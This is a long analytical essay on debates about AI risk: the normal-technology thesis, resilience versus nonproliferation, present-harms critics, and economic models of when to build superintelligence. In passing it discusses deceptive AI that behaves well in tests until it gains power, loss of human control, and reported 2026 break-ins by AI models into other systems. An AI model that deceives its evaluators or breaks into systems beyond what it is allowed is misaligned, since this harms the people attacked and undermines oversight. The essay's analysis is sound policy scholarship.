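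Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of supervising AI, much as factory workers came to supervise machines. They don't want a person to approve every action, because they think that person would end up approving actions without checking them, or the company would lose business to a less careful rival. Companies would have a commercial reason to supervise AI well, because badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. Regulation would cover the cases where that reason is too weak.

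They apply the same reasoning to the "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI that takes an order to make paperclips so literally that it seizes the world's resources. They argue that nobody would give such a system great power, because it would already have failed at smaller jobs. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might steal them, and its owners would shut it down.

This works for a foolish system, but less well for a deceptive one, which might behave perfectly in every small job until it had the power to do otherwise. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem. They point out that developers can examine a model's internals and that better AI also helps to detect deception. But their argument about small jobs assumes that good behaviour in a test predicts good behaviour later, which is false for a deceptive system.

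Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk is zero. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more measurements then settled the question. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because no amount of observation is likely to tell us whether it will happen. Calling a risk speculative is therefore a reason to do more research and doesn't imply that the risk is small. Narayanan and Kapoor reject attempts to estimate the probability of catastrophic misalignment because they see no sound basis for a number.

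### Stopping a phishing attack

People who fear AI misuse often want to limit who can obtain the most capable systems, for example through licences, controls on chip exports or bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Narayanan and Kapoor call this nonproliferation. They prefer resilience, by which they mean preparing society to limit the damage when harm occurs.

"AI as Normal Technology" gives the example of a phishing attack, in which a criminal sends an employee a deceptive email to steal a password. The attacker searches social media for personal details, picks a target, writes a convincing message and uses the stolen password to enter the company's network. AI can help with every step, and no step looks criminal by itself. A model cannot determine from a request for a persuasive email whether the sender works in marketing or fraud. If its developer makes it refuse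 such requests to keep criminals from using it, honest users lose a useful tool.

The defences that work best against phishing act after the email has been written. Email filters catch suspicious messages, browsers block malicious websites, and training helps employees recognise a trick. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a criminal sends 10,000 emails to a company. The filter stops 90% of them, the browser blocks half of the rest, and employees ignore 80% of what remains, so 100 succeed. If AI makes the emails more convincing, so that the filter stops only 80% and employees ignore only 60%, then 400 succeed. The company can get back to 100 without anyone restricting the AI model, by improving its browser protection until it blocks seven in every eight of the attempts that reach it. The same improvement would also work against emails written by people.

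### Why not stop the spread?

Nonproliferation depends on a few companies and governments keeping control, and a single failure could defeat it. If someone stole a model's weights or found a cheaper way to train one, society would face the danger without having built other defences. When many products depend on a few models, a flaw in one model also affects every product built on it, much as computer worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. Concentrating control of AI also gives the few who hold it more power over everyone else, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider one of the technology's main dangers.

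In May 2026 they developed this argument in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They compared AI with nuclear weapons. Governments have slowed the spread of those weapons at enormous cost, and were able to partly because building one requires enriched uranium. AI has no such bottleneck, they wrote, and open-weight models are at most a few months behind the best closed ones. A government that wanted to keep dangerous capabilities scarce would have to keep adding restrictions, first on open models and perhaps later on what researchers may publish. They cited the US government's attempts to restrict encryption, which included a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and officials eventually reversed those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

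A delay of a few months still has some value when defences take a long time to put in place. Kapoor and Narayanan accept a version of this point. They say that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare, and they call chip export controls a modest measure, but they object to relying on delay as the main defence.

In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend protecting the free press, hiring technical experts into government, funding research on risks, requiring developers to report harmful incidents and protecting whistleblowers. These measures would help whether or not AI turns out to be a normal technology. Others, such as encouraging open models and competition, would help if it is normal but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this and recommend pursuing such measures cautiously and being ready to change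 course, although nobody can recall an open model after its release.

Resilience also needs a capable government, because it requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can restrict one company with an order. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government is bad at this and that its efforts so far have been "underwhelming", but they see this as a reason to improve ordinary policymaking. A critic could reply that nonproliferation should not be judged against an ideal version of resilience that no government has delivered.

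### Harms they expect

A normal technology can still cause harm. The Industrial Revolution brought harsh working conditions and exploitation as well as new wealth. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to do serious damage by using AI to advance their own interests. The harms they list include mass surveillance, heavy job losses in some occupations, greater inequality and the erosion of democracy. If AI is normal, they write, these risks matter far more than the catastrophic ones.

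Narayanan and Kapoor do not trust markets to prevent all harm from AI. They point out that self-driving car companies with weaker safety practices tended to fall behind, but that competition in social media pushed companies towards more aggressive designs. It was also hard to prove which harms the recommendation algorithms had caused, and regulators acted slowly. Since future uses of AI could resemble either case, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to gather evidence early, including by monitoring how people use AI and how it fails. Casper and colleagues, who started out more worried about AI, reached a similar conclusion.

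### Attackers do not wait for adoption

Kapoor and Narayanan's argument that AI spreads slowly applies to jobs and the economy, but not to misuse. They acknowledge in their 2026 follow-up that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". A hospital may need years to adopt an AI system, while a criminal can start using one immediately. For misuse, they rely instead on the balance between attackers and defenders.

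They wrote the follow-up in response to the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), Thompson accepted their account of the labour market but thought AI's dangers justified much stronger government action. He was especially worried about models gaining abilities their developers had not foreseen.

Kapoor and Narayanan answered with the history of cybersecurity. Programs that anyone can download have searched software for flaws at superhuman scale for years. Defenders gained more from these programs than attackers did, partly because defenders had better access to the systems they were testing. But for a time in the early internet, 15-year-olds could bring down major websites, and Kapoor and Narayanan do not expect the move to AI to be smooth either. They name schools, hospitals and power grids as poorly defended.

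The barriers to adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe protect society from sudden economic change, but they also make this problem worse by delaying defences. A hospital has to take the time to test new security software, pay for it and train its staff, while an attacker faces no such delay.

*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, reaches some of the same policy conclusions for the opposite reason. It argues that because AI is not normal, countries must not slow down their defences while adversaries improve their attacks. It also objects that a gradual start does not show that AI will keep behaving like past technologies. This is a fair criticism of the historical comparison, but it does not establish whether or when AI will depart from the pattern.

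### Inside an AI company

The barriers to adoption are weakest inside the companies that build AI. A company that uses its newest model for AI research is the inventor, product developer and customer at once. It needs no approval from a medical regulator, its staff know the technology, and most of the work happens on computers. AI could therefore speed up AI research long before it changes hospitals or law firms.

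In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that strict speed limits hold back AI progress, and that control is enough without alignment. If internal use can make models much more capable quickly, the rest of society may have to adapt to a sudden change.

Narayanan and Kapoor considered this possibility in 2025. They noted that AI development already relied heavily on AI, and thought a gradual increase in automation more likely than a single moment of takeoff. They also argued that faster invention does little by itself, because harm comes from deployment. This second argument is weaker, since a company that gives AI agents access to its own computers has deployed them, even if no customer ever sees them. One of the models behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was still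 in internal testing at OpenAI, and Anthropic and Meta later disclosed break-ins by their own models, according to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity revive a long-running debate* (2026).

### When there is no recovery

Resilience works best when society can absorb some failures. A company can survive 100 successful phishing emails out of 10,000, but a single successful release of a deadly and highly contagious pathogen could kill millions, so a defence that stops most attempts might not be enough.

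Narayanan and Kapoor's definition of resilience also includes making harm less likely after a shock, such as the release of a model that could help terrorists. Against biological weapons, they recommend screening orders for synthetic biology products, tracking dangerous materials and paying trusted experts to look for gaps. An attacker with excellent instructions from an AI model would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. These defences are sensible and would also help against attackers who don't use AI. But they have to work the first time, so they are a form of prevention at a later stage of the attack.

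Loss of control is harder to address with this approach. If an AI system became powerful enough to stop people from correcting it, the auditors and circuit breakers would no longer matter. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that ordinary controls can keep it from becoming that powerful, so their case for resilience against this danger depends on their earlier claim about capability and power.

### Common ground with AI 2027

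In the same month as Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, members of the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent within a few years. That November, the two groups issued a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The AI 2027 team still expected AI to radically transform the world in the coming decade, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected gradual, year-on-year improvement.

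The two groups agreed on more than their reputations suggest. According to an AI-generated abstract of their statement, both regard alignment as unsolved and think safety cannot depend on training alone. They want to keep AI from controlling critical systems on its own, and they favour transparency rules for developers, independent audits and governments that can track what the companies are doing. Both also oppose unmonitored recursive self-improvement and welcome the beneficial spread of AI through the economy. Governments could act on most of this without deciding which group is right about the future.

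### The record of 2026

Much of the economic evidence from 2026 fits the normal-technology view. When Thompson wrote in May, American growth was about average and unemployment was below 5%. Employment and wages rose even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable to AI, though averages like these can hide losses among particular groups. AI agents also remained less dependable than their best results suggested. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues proposed that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind.

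Software engineering is probably the best evidence for treating AI as a normal technology. In a September 2026 note, Narayanan wrote that AI now wrote nearly all the code at many companies. Companies released software somewhat faster, but they still needed programmers, and it was unclear whether users were better off. Some people had expected this use of AI to make programmers obsolete and cause an explosion of new software.

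Other developments are harder to reconcile with the view. In May, Google claimed that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues criticised the claim on their blog, *AI as Normal Technology*, because the "single prompt" ran to thousands of lines and Google had released neither the code nor the records of the run. But they accepted that the experiment added to "mounting evidence" that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no human help. METR's guess that AI accounts for most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic is a more direct challenge to the view, though Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* presents it alongside several sceptical analyses.

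In a September note, Narayanan responded to Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI was doing. He argued that automating tasks is different from automating a whole process, and that neither guarantees faster progress. The share of work at Anthropic's highest level of automation was still 0%. He expected humans to keep doing the hard-to-define work between tasks, even if AI did every task that people could clearly specify. He considers this bottleneck useful because it gives people regular opportunities to notice what AI is doing and intervene.

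It is hard to say what evidence would change Narayanan and Kapoor's minds. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they suggested that readers who had moved towards their view because GPT-5 disappointed them might have misunderstood it. Their thesis concerns how society absorbs AI, so a single model cannot confirm or refute it, however disappointing or impressive the model is. The thesis is still testable, because its claim about slow adoption would be wrong if companies rapidly handed consequential decisions to AI with little human supervision, especially if they did so without serious accidents.

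In a July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan also said that the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as recursive self-improvement. In 2025 he and Kapoor had rejected fast-takeoff scenarios and seen no need to plan for what might follow. By September 2026 he was writing that a fully closed loop, in which AI improves itself without people, could end human control, and that it would be a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a developer uses. That brings him close to Amodei, who also wants a law to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

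The philosopher Dan Williams, in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), separates claims about where AI is heading from claims about how fast and how far it will go. Given his condition, Narayanan could still be right about the speed of economic change even if AI companies are moving towards the closed loop. But the condition also exposes a weakness in the original argument. Narayanan and Kapoor expected market forces to keep people in control, because poorly supervised AI makes costly mistakes. If AI research eventually goes faster without people, competition will push companies to remove the human bottleneck that Narayanan wants to keep.

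## The case for putting present harms first

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to do serious damage with AI, for example through mass surveillance. Another group of critics says that much of this damage is already happening, and that governments should deal with it before they plan for systems that have not been built yet. The best known of these critics include Timnit Gebru, a former Google researcher who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR); Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research; the linguist Emily Bender; and the philosopher Émile Torres.

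In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Hanna and Bender point to wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through management software. They argue that making AI also causes harm. Companies train models on the work of artists and writers without paying them, and contractors do repetitive and often traumatic work labelling data to keep the worst output out of the finished product.

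Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, says in an interview excerpted in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* that many poor and marginalised people are already at risk from AI systems. She argues that if society takes threats seriously only when they also endanger the most privileged person in the world, it implies that the other threats did not matter until then.

The critics also want to keep the blame on people. In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Gebru, Bender and two co-authors replied in a statement published by DAIR (2023) that talk of "powerful digital minds" leads people to see the software as an agent, when accountability belongs to its builders. If police arrest the wrong man after a face-recognition match, someone who thinks of AI as a mind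 may blame the software, while the critics would ask who sold it and why an officer trusted it. They want companies to disclose their training data and model designs and to be held accountable for what their products do.

This position has the advantage of needing no forecast. A wrongful arrest has a known date and victim, and a regulator can check whether a new rule made such arrests rarer. But the existence of present harms doesn't show that future ones can wait. To argue that they can, critics make three further claims, any of which could be true without the others. They say that discussing speculative risks draws attention away from harms people suffer now, that talk of immense future power advertises the products, and that companies that define the risks can shape regulation to suit themselves.

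### Does talk of extinction crowd out other concerns?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether hearing about existential risk crowds out people's concern about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total, and registered 69 hypotheses in advance. The first experiment had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and balanced the samples for gender and political ideology.

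In each experiment, one group read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups. Participants in the first experiment then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that this question mixed up likelihood and impact, so they asked about those two separately in the second experiment, and about capability, likelihood and impact in the third.

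If the crowding-out claim is right, reading about extinction should lower people's ratings of immediate harms. The table shows how those ratings changed. The adjusted p-value is the probability, corrected for the number of tests, of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
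|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The only fall was in the second experiment. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and did not recur in the larger third experiment. The headlines did raise ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on the five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, though the evidence on the ten-point scale was weaker. Even so, participants in the third experiment thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, and rated the impact of the two about equally.

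*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a reply from people worried about extinction, took this as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

Her wording is better, because nobody in the experiments had to give anything up. A participant can worry more about extinction without worrying less about bias, but a legislative committee that spends four of its ten hearing days on loss of control has only six left for other issues, such as wage theft. Space on newspaper front pages is limited in the same way. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people see chatbots as human, likewise concludes that the results are evidence against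 distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

Testing institutions would require comparing budgets, hearings and laws over time. Hanna and Bender instead give an example. In the summer of 2023, AI executives met President Biden and made voluntary commitments, which Hanna and Bender call toothless and aimed at theoretical dangers. The example fits their claim, but it doesn't show that the government would otherwise have passed strict rules on housing discrimination.

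Messages about extinction may draw less public attention away from other issues than either side assumes. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and campaign groups, report that these messages have not mobilised people for long, and that concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health.

### Is fear good advertising?

UW Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026) quotes Bender's view that when companies say "AI", they mean "venture capitalists, please give us money". In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour explains that a frightening product might attract investors because a technology that could kill everyone must be extremely powerful, and investors will pay a great deal for a share in it.

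The best evidence for this claim is the system card OpenAI published with GPT-4, a report on the model's training and failures. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) found that the card included an alarming story about the model but left out the prompts and interventions from the people running the test. Companies publish these cards voluntarily, and the magazine suggests that companies make their products sound scary because the stories spread well. The omission made the model seem more independent than it was, though it does not prove that motive.

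Some observers of the July 2026 break-ins noted that people had disabled some of the guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, according to ABC News. That makes the break-ins weaker evidence of how the models would behave with every guardrail in place.

The claim that these warnings are salesmanship is harder to test when critics apply it to everything a company does. Gebru told Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, that OpenAI and Anthropic had been raising the alarm while they prepared to sell shares to the public and sought defence contracts, and that they were now using the danger as an excuse not to sell shares. If both a planned share sale and a cancelled one count as evidence for the claim, it is difficult to say what would count against it.

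*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions whether the warnings caused the investment. It offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the money and the rush that followed made people worry. Fear can also hurt sales. A model that can break into other companies may impress an investor, but a bank that wants an assistant for its accounts has good reason to avoid one that does so without being asked.

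Even if warnings sell products, they could still be true. Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, made this point against a 2023 editorial in which *Nature* said the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by encouraging investment and weakening arguments for regulation. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), Price advises decision-makers to ignore attacks on the motives of people who give warnings, unless those motives bear on whether the advice is credible. A company's commercial interest is a good reason to distrust a claim that only the company can check, such as a result from an unreleased model, but not to reject a claim that outsiders can verify.

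Many of the people giving warnings also have nothing to sell. Alan Turing predicted in 1951, long before there were AI companies to invest in, that machines would eventually take control. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* acknowledges this, though it is otherwise hostile to such warnings. Some support comes from the political left, where suspicion of the industry is strongest. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) told readers of *The Nation* to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation.

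### What the companies lobbied for

Critics suspect that companies use distant dangers to escape rules on their present products. If they do, there should be evidence of it in their lobbying. In 2022 OpenAI privately urged European officials not to classify general-purpose models such as GPT-3 as high-risk under the planned AI Act, which would have brought heavy duties. In 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, signed a public statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The suspicion is reasonable in this case, although OpenAI made its request before Altman signed the statement.

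The companies have also fought rules meant to prevent catastrophes. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans for the largest models and let the state sue developers over disasters. Anthropic sought changes that weakened the bill, then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a milder bill that California adopted. OpenAI asked the governor to let companies satisfy the state's requirements by following European or federal ones.

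Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws that same year. The ban would have blocked many state rules on present harms as well as rules on frontier models. Amodei opposed it publicly, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it.

The AI industry then began spending on elections. Leading the Future, a political fund launched in August 2025, raised more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a bill on frontier AI safety. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group supporting candidates who favour regulation.

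Several of the largest companies and investors spent heavily to stop frontier rules, which doesn't fit the idea that companies shared a plan to win favourable rules through fear. The record gives more support to the narrower claim that companies shape the details of the rules. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow their own safety frameworks, which the leading companies had already begun to write. A company can support such a law without changing much, and the officials who supervise it then start from the company's own account of the dangers.

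That influence has limits, since OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework but is still legally required to address "harmful manipulation". Some dangers, however, are missing from both lists. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose, from 24 risks, the three that concerned them most for the years to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%, and the centralisation of power came second, with 23.5%. OpenAI's four legal categories include the first but not the second, and a leading AI company is badly placed to judge whether companies like itself have too much power.

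### Measures that serve both sides

Some work would help with both present and future harms. If developers had to disclose how they trained a model, as Gebru and her colleagues want, researchers could use the information to look for bias and dangerous abilities. In the abstract of their paper, Gebru and Torres also recommend building systems for defined tasks instead of pursuing AGI. An engineer can test a program that reads X-rays against that task, but nobody can list every use of a general system. Narrow tools would also be much less likely to escape human control, so people who fear extinction have reason to like the proposal.

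*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a paper listed on DAIR's website, also argues that the ideas behind the AGI race descend from the twentieth-century eugenics movement, and that supporters of these ideas use the language of safety to evade accountability. This history may explain whose interests developers overlook, but it does not show whether a particular model is dangerous, and the case for narrow tools does not depend on it.

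Present harms can also make later catastrophes more likely, as *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues. For example, a country whose citizens no longer trust any source of news might respond badly to an epidemic, whether or not AI helped cause it. Harms that accumulate slowly could therefore matter even to someone who cares only about extinction.

In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2025) asks the two camps to stop fighting. He wrote the essay in the week between leaving Google and joining Anthropic. He sees the camps' worries as points on one spectrum. Cheap phishing requires models only slightly better than those of early 2025, mass unemployment requires much better ones, and extinction requires better ones still. In 2019 he went to a dinner at OpenAI to argue that the company's caution about GPT-2, an early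 language model, was unreasonable. He still thinks GPT-2 was harmless, but only because it was so incompetent, and he now believes the people who worried about its successors were right.

Some conflicts remain even with shared measures. An audit of hiring software and a test of whether a model can help make a pathogen need different experts, and a small agency may have to choose between them because it can afford only one.

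### Who chooses which futures to plan for

The critics' case is strongest here, because the people who choose are few and unrepresentative. Companies decide which capabilities to track, and their employees provide much of the evidence. Journalists treat the people who build AI as the experts on what it will do to society. Bender complains in Prospect about how the news decides who counts as an expert, and the magazine adds that the press either ignores critics or puts them in a "sceptics box". Knowing how to train a model does not make someone an expert on labour markets or policing, though it does help in judging what the model can do.

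*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that wealthy people in the global North frame existential risk as the most important danger. It adds that even the usual discussions of immediate harms don't capture what AI may do in poorer countries, and mentions Kenya, where misinformation was a serious problem before large language models existed.

Gebru and her colleagues would give a say to migrants facing automated border controls, workers who filter disturbing output, and artists whose work companies have used. These people know what happens when a company deploys a system on people who cannot refuse it, though they could not tell a government how likely a model is to escape human control. A committee of AI developers and their former colleagues would probably miss some of what these people know.

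## The case that delay costs more than it saves

Roughly 62 million people die every year, and if advanced AI could help cure what kills them, many of them would die because of a year's delay. Delay would also slow economic growth, and a country that delayed alone could lose ground to its rivals.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to draw attention to the dangers of AI with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. But in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) answers the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by pointing out that everyone alive today will eventually die if nobody builds it, too. He compares AI development to surgery for severe heart disease rather than to Russian roulette, because the patient may die on the operating table but will certainly die without the operation.

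### Trading growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. An economics journal published the paper in 2024.

In Jones's simplest model, society decides how many years to run a powerful AI system. Each year it runs raises consumption (what people can buy and use) by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Jones says he made up the 1%. The 10% is deliberately generous, since American growth has averaged about 2% a year for 150 years.

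Let g be the growth rate, δ the yearly risk of extinction, and v the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Another year of AI brings a gain of g and an expected loss of δ × v, so society should continue until v = g/δ. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, and the average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so v is now about 6. With growth of 10% and a risk of 1%, g/δ is 10. Society should therefore start using the AI and stop when v reaches 10.

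The value of life rises relative to consumption because richer people have more to lose and gain less from extra money. It rises faster when the value of extra consumption falls faster. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, which economists call log utility, consumption has to grow 55-fold before v reaches 10. That takes 40 years, by which time the total risk of extinction is about 1 in 3. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, v reaches 10 when consumption has grown by 57%. Society then stops after four and a half years, when the total risk is about 4%.

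A small change in the yearly risk matters just as much. If the risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is 5, which is already below 6, so society should never switch the system on under either assumption. Nobody can currently tell a yearly risk of 1% from one of 2%, so the model can't settle whether to go ahead, but it does show what people would have to know or assume to decide.

In Jones's second model, society faces a single risk of extinction when it adopts the AI, instead of a risk every year. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth accepting in three cases. The number γ measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more.

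| What each doubling of consumption adds | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost as much as the last (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Half as much as the last (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| A quarter as much as the last (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the lower two rows, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because there is a limit to how much good money can do anyone. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because medicine adds years of life and extinction takes them away, so the two are in the same units, and Jones does not assume that extra years lose value as extra money does. With log utility, infinite wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction, a result Jones finds unappealing. For anyone who shares that reaction, growth is a weak reason to hurry, and the case for hurrying depends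 mainly on what AI could do for medicine.

Jones's model left out the possibility of making AI safer before using it. Houlden (2024) added pauses to that model in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*. After correcting a coding error in 2025, Houlden found cases in which pausing is best for society.

### Paying to reduce the risk

Society can also spend money on making AI safer, with or without a pause. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) notes that American policymakers value a life at roughly $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US GDP per person. If the danger falls within the next 20 years, that could justify spending 5% of GDP a year on reducing it, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the cases Jones modelled, it was worth spending at least 1% of GDP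 a year even when future generations were given no weight. *preventing the terminator scenario*, an investor's summary of the paper by Klement, gives a figure of 29.5% when they are given weight.

These sums look less strange when compared with the response to Covid-19. Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. The comparison has a weakness, because people in 2020 had a fairly good idea of which measures would slow the virus, while nobody knows how much safety an extra billion dollars of AI research would buy. Still, someone who opposes a pause on economic grounds has good economic reasons to support a large safety budget.

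### When to operate

Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today and leaves future generations to separate work. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. At that rate, people would live for about 1,400 more years on average. If x is the chance that the AI kills everyone, launching it immediately increases life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true when x is below about 97%.

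That figure depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If AI added only 20 years to the 40, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

Bostrom also calculates how long to wait before launch if safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. At a risk of 20%, waiting one year removes 2 percentage points. But in his model 2.5% of people die during that year, and each loses an 80% chance of a very long life, which lowers the average person's chance by about 2 points. The gain and loss nearly cancel, and *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a best delay of only eight months. At a risk of 50%, waiting a year removes 5 points of risk, while deaths during the wait lower the average chance of a very long life by little more than 1 point, so the best delay is 9.4 years. After that delay, the risk at launch is still about 19%.

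The best delay is shorter when safety research is very fast, because the work is soon done, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. If research achieved nothing, launching immediately would be best in Bostrom's simplest timing model, even at a 95% risk.

The model overstates the harm of short delays. About 62 million people die each year, which is less than 1% of the world's population. The model uses a rate of 2.5% because it assumes that people with 40 years left on average are equally likely to die in any year. At the actual rate, waiting a year when the risk is 20% would lose about 0.6 points instead of 2, and a longer delay would be worthwhile. The correction matters less for delays of several decades, since the people now alive would be older and dying at a higher rate.

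#### A short pause near the end

Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety research moves at a constant speed. Until a dangerous system exists, researchers have to work on weaker ones. Once it exists, they can test it under controlled conditions and perhaps use it to help with the research. He therefore expects a burst of progress that soon fades, and favours "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards AGI and pausing briefly before full deployment.

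In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and research removes 5% of the risk each year until then. When AGI arrives, the yearly rate jumps to 70% for about four months, falls to 25% for a year, and then returns to 5%. The best pause is about nine months if the starting risk is 20%, and 1.3 years if it is 50%. If the starting risk is 1%, there is no reason to pause.

Bostrom's recommendation depends on these rates of progress, which he chose himself, and on the system being safe to study. Amodei wants the extra time before AI reaches critical levels, whereas Bostrom would take most of it afterwards. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that there would be no second chance after a first failure to control such a system, Bostrom's pause comes at a dangerous moment.

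How a pause comes about also matters. Bostrom is relatively comfortable with a leading developer using its lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he puts the current lead at only a few months, which may be too short for the pause his model favours. He is more worried about pauses that governments impose. A ban that exempted national security could push AI work into the military. Enforcing a ban might require a powerful system of surveillance and control, and a brief moratorium could become permanent.

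He also considers replacing a fixed delay with safety tests, so that developers launch sooner if a system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. That would help only if the people in charge were willing to act on a bad result.

### Counting people not yet born

Counting only people now alive, delaying AI can lose more lives than it saves, though counting future generations can reverse that result. In a hypothetical case, a one-year delay lowers the risk of extinction by half a percentage point. If AI would have saved everyone who dies in that year, the delay loses 62 million lives. It saves an expected 40 million, which is 0.5% of the 8 billion people now alive.

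The result changes when the calculation includes 100 billion people who will be born later if humanity survives. At the current rate of about 130 million births a year, that many births would take less than 800 years. The same half-point reduction in risk then saves 0.5% of 108 billion people, or 540 million, which is almost nine times as many as die because of the delay. Bostrom notes that his 2003 paper showed that even very long delays can be best, from a standpoint that includes future people, if they reduce existential risk.

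Jones found a case that seems to point the other way. If the same number of people are born every year and AI doubles their lifespans, someone who judges outcomes by the total years people will ever live should accept an extinction risk of up to 50%, because a 50% chance of twice as many years is worth as much as the original number for certain. However, this compares using AI now with never using it. If society can wait a few years and launch more safely, later generations still get the longer lives, and counting them favours waiting again.

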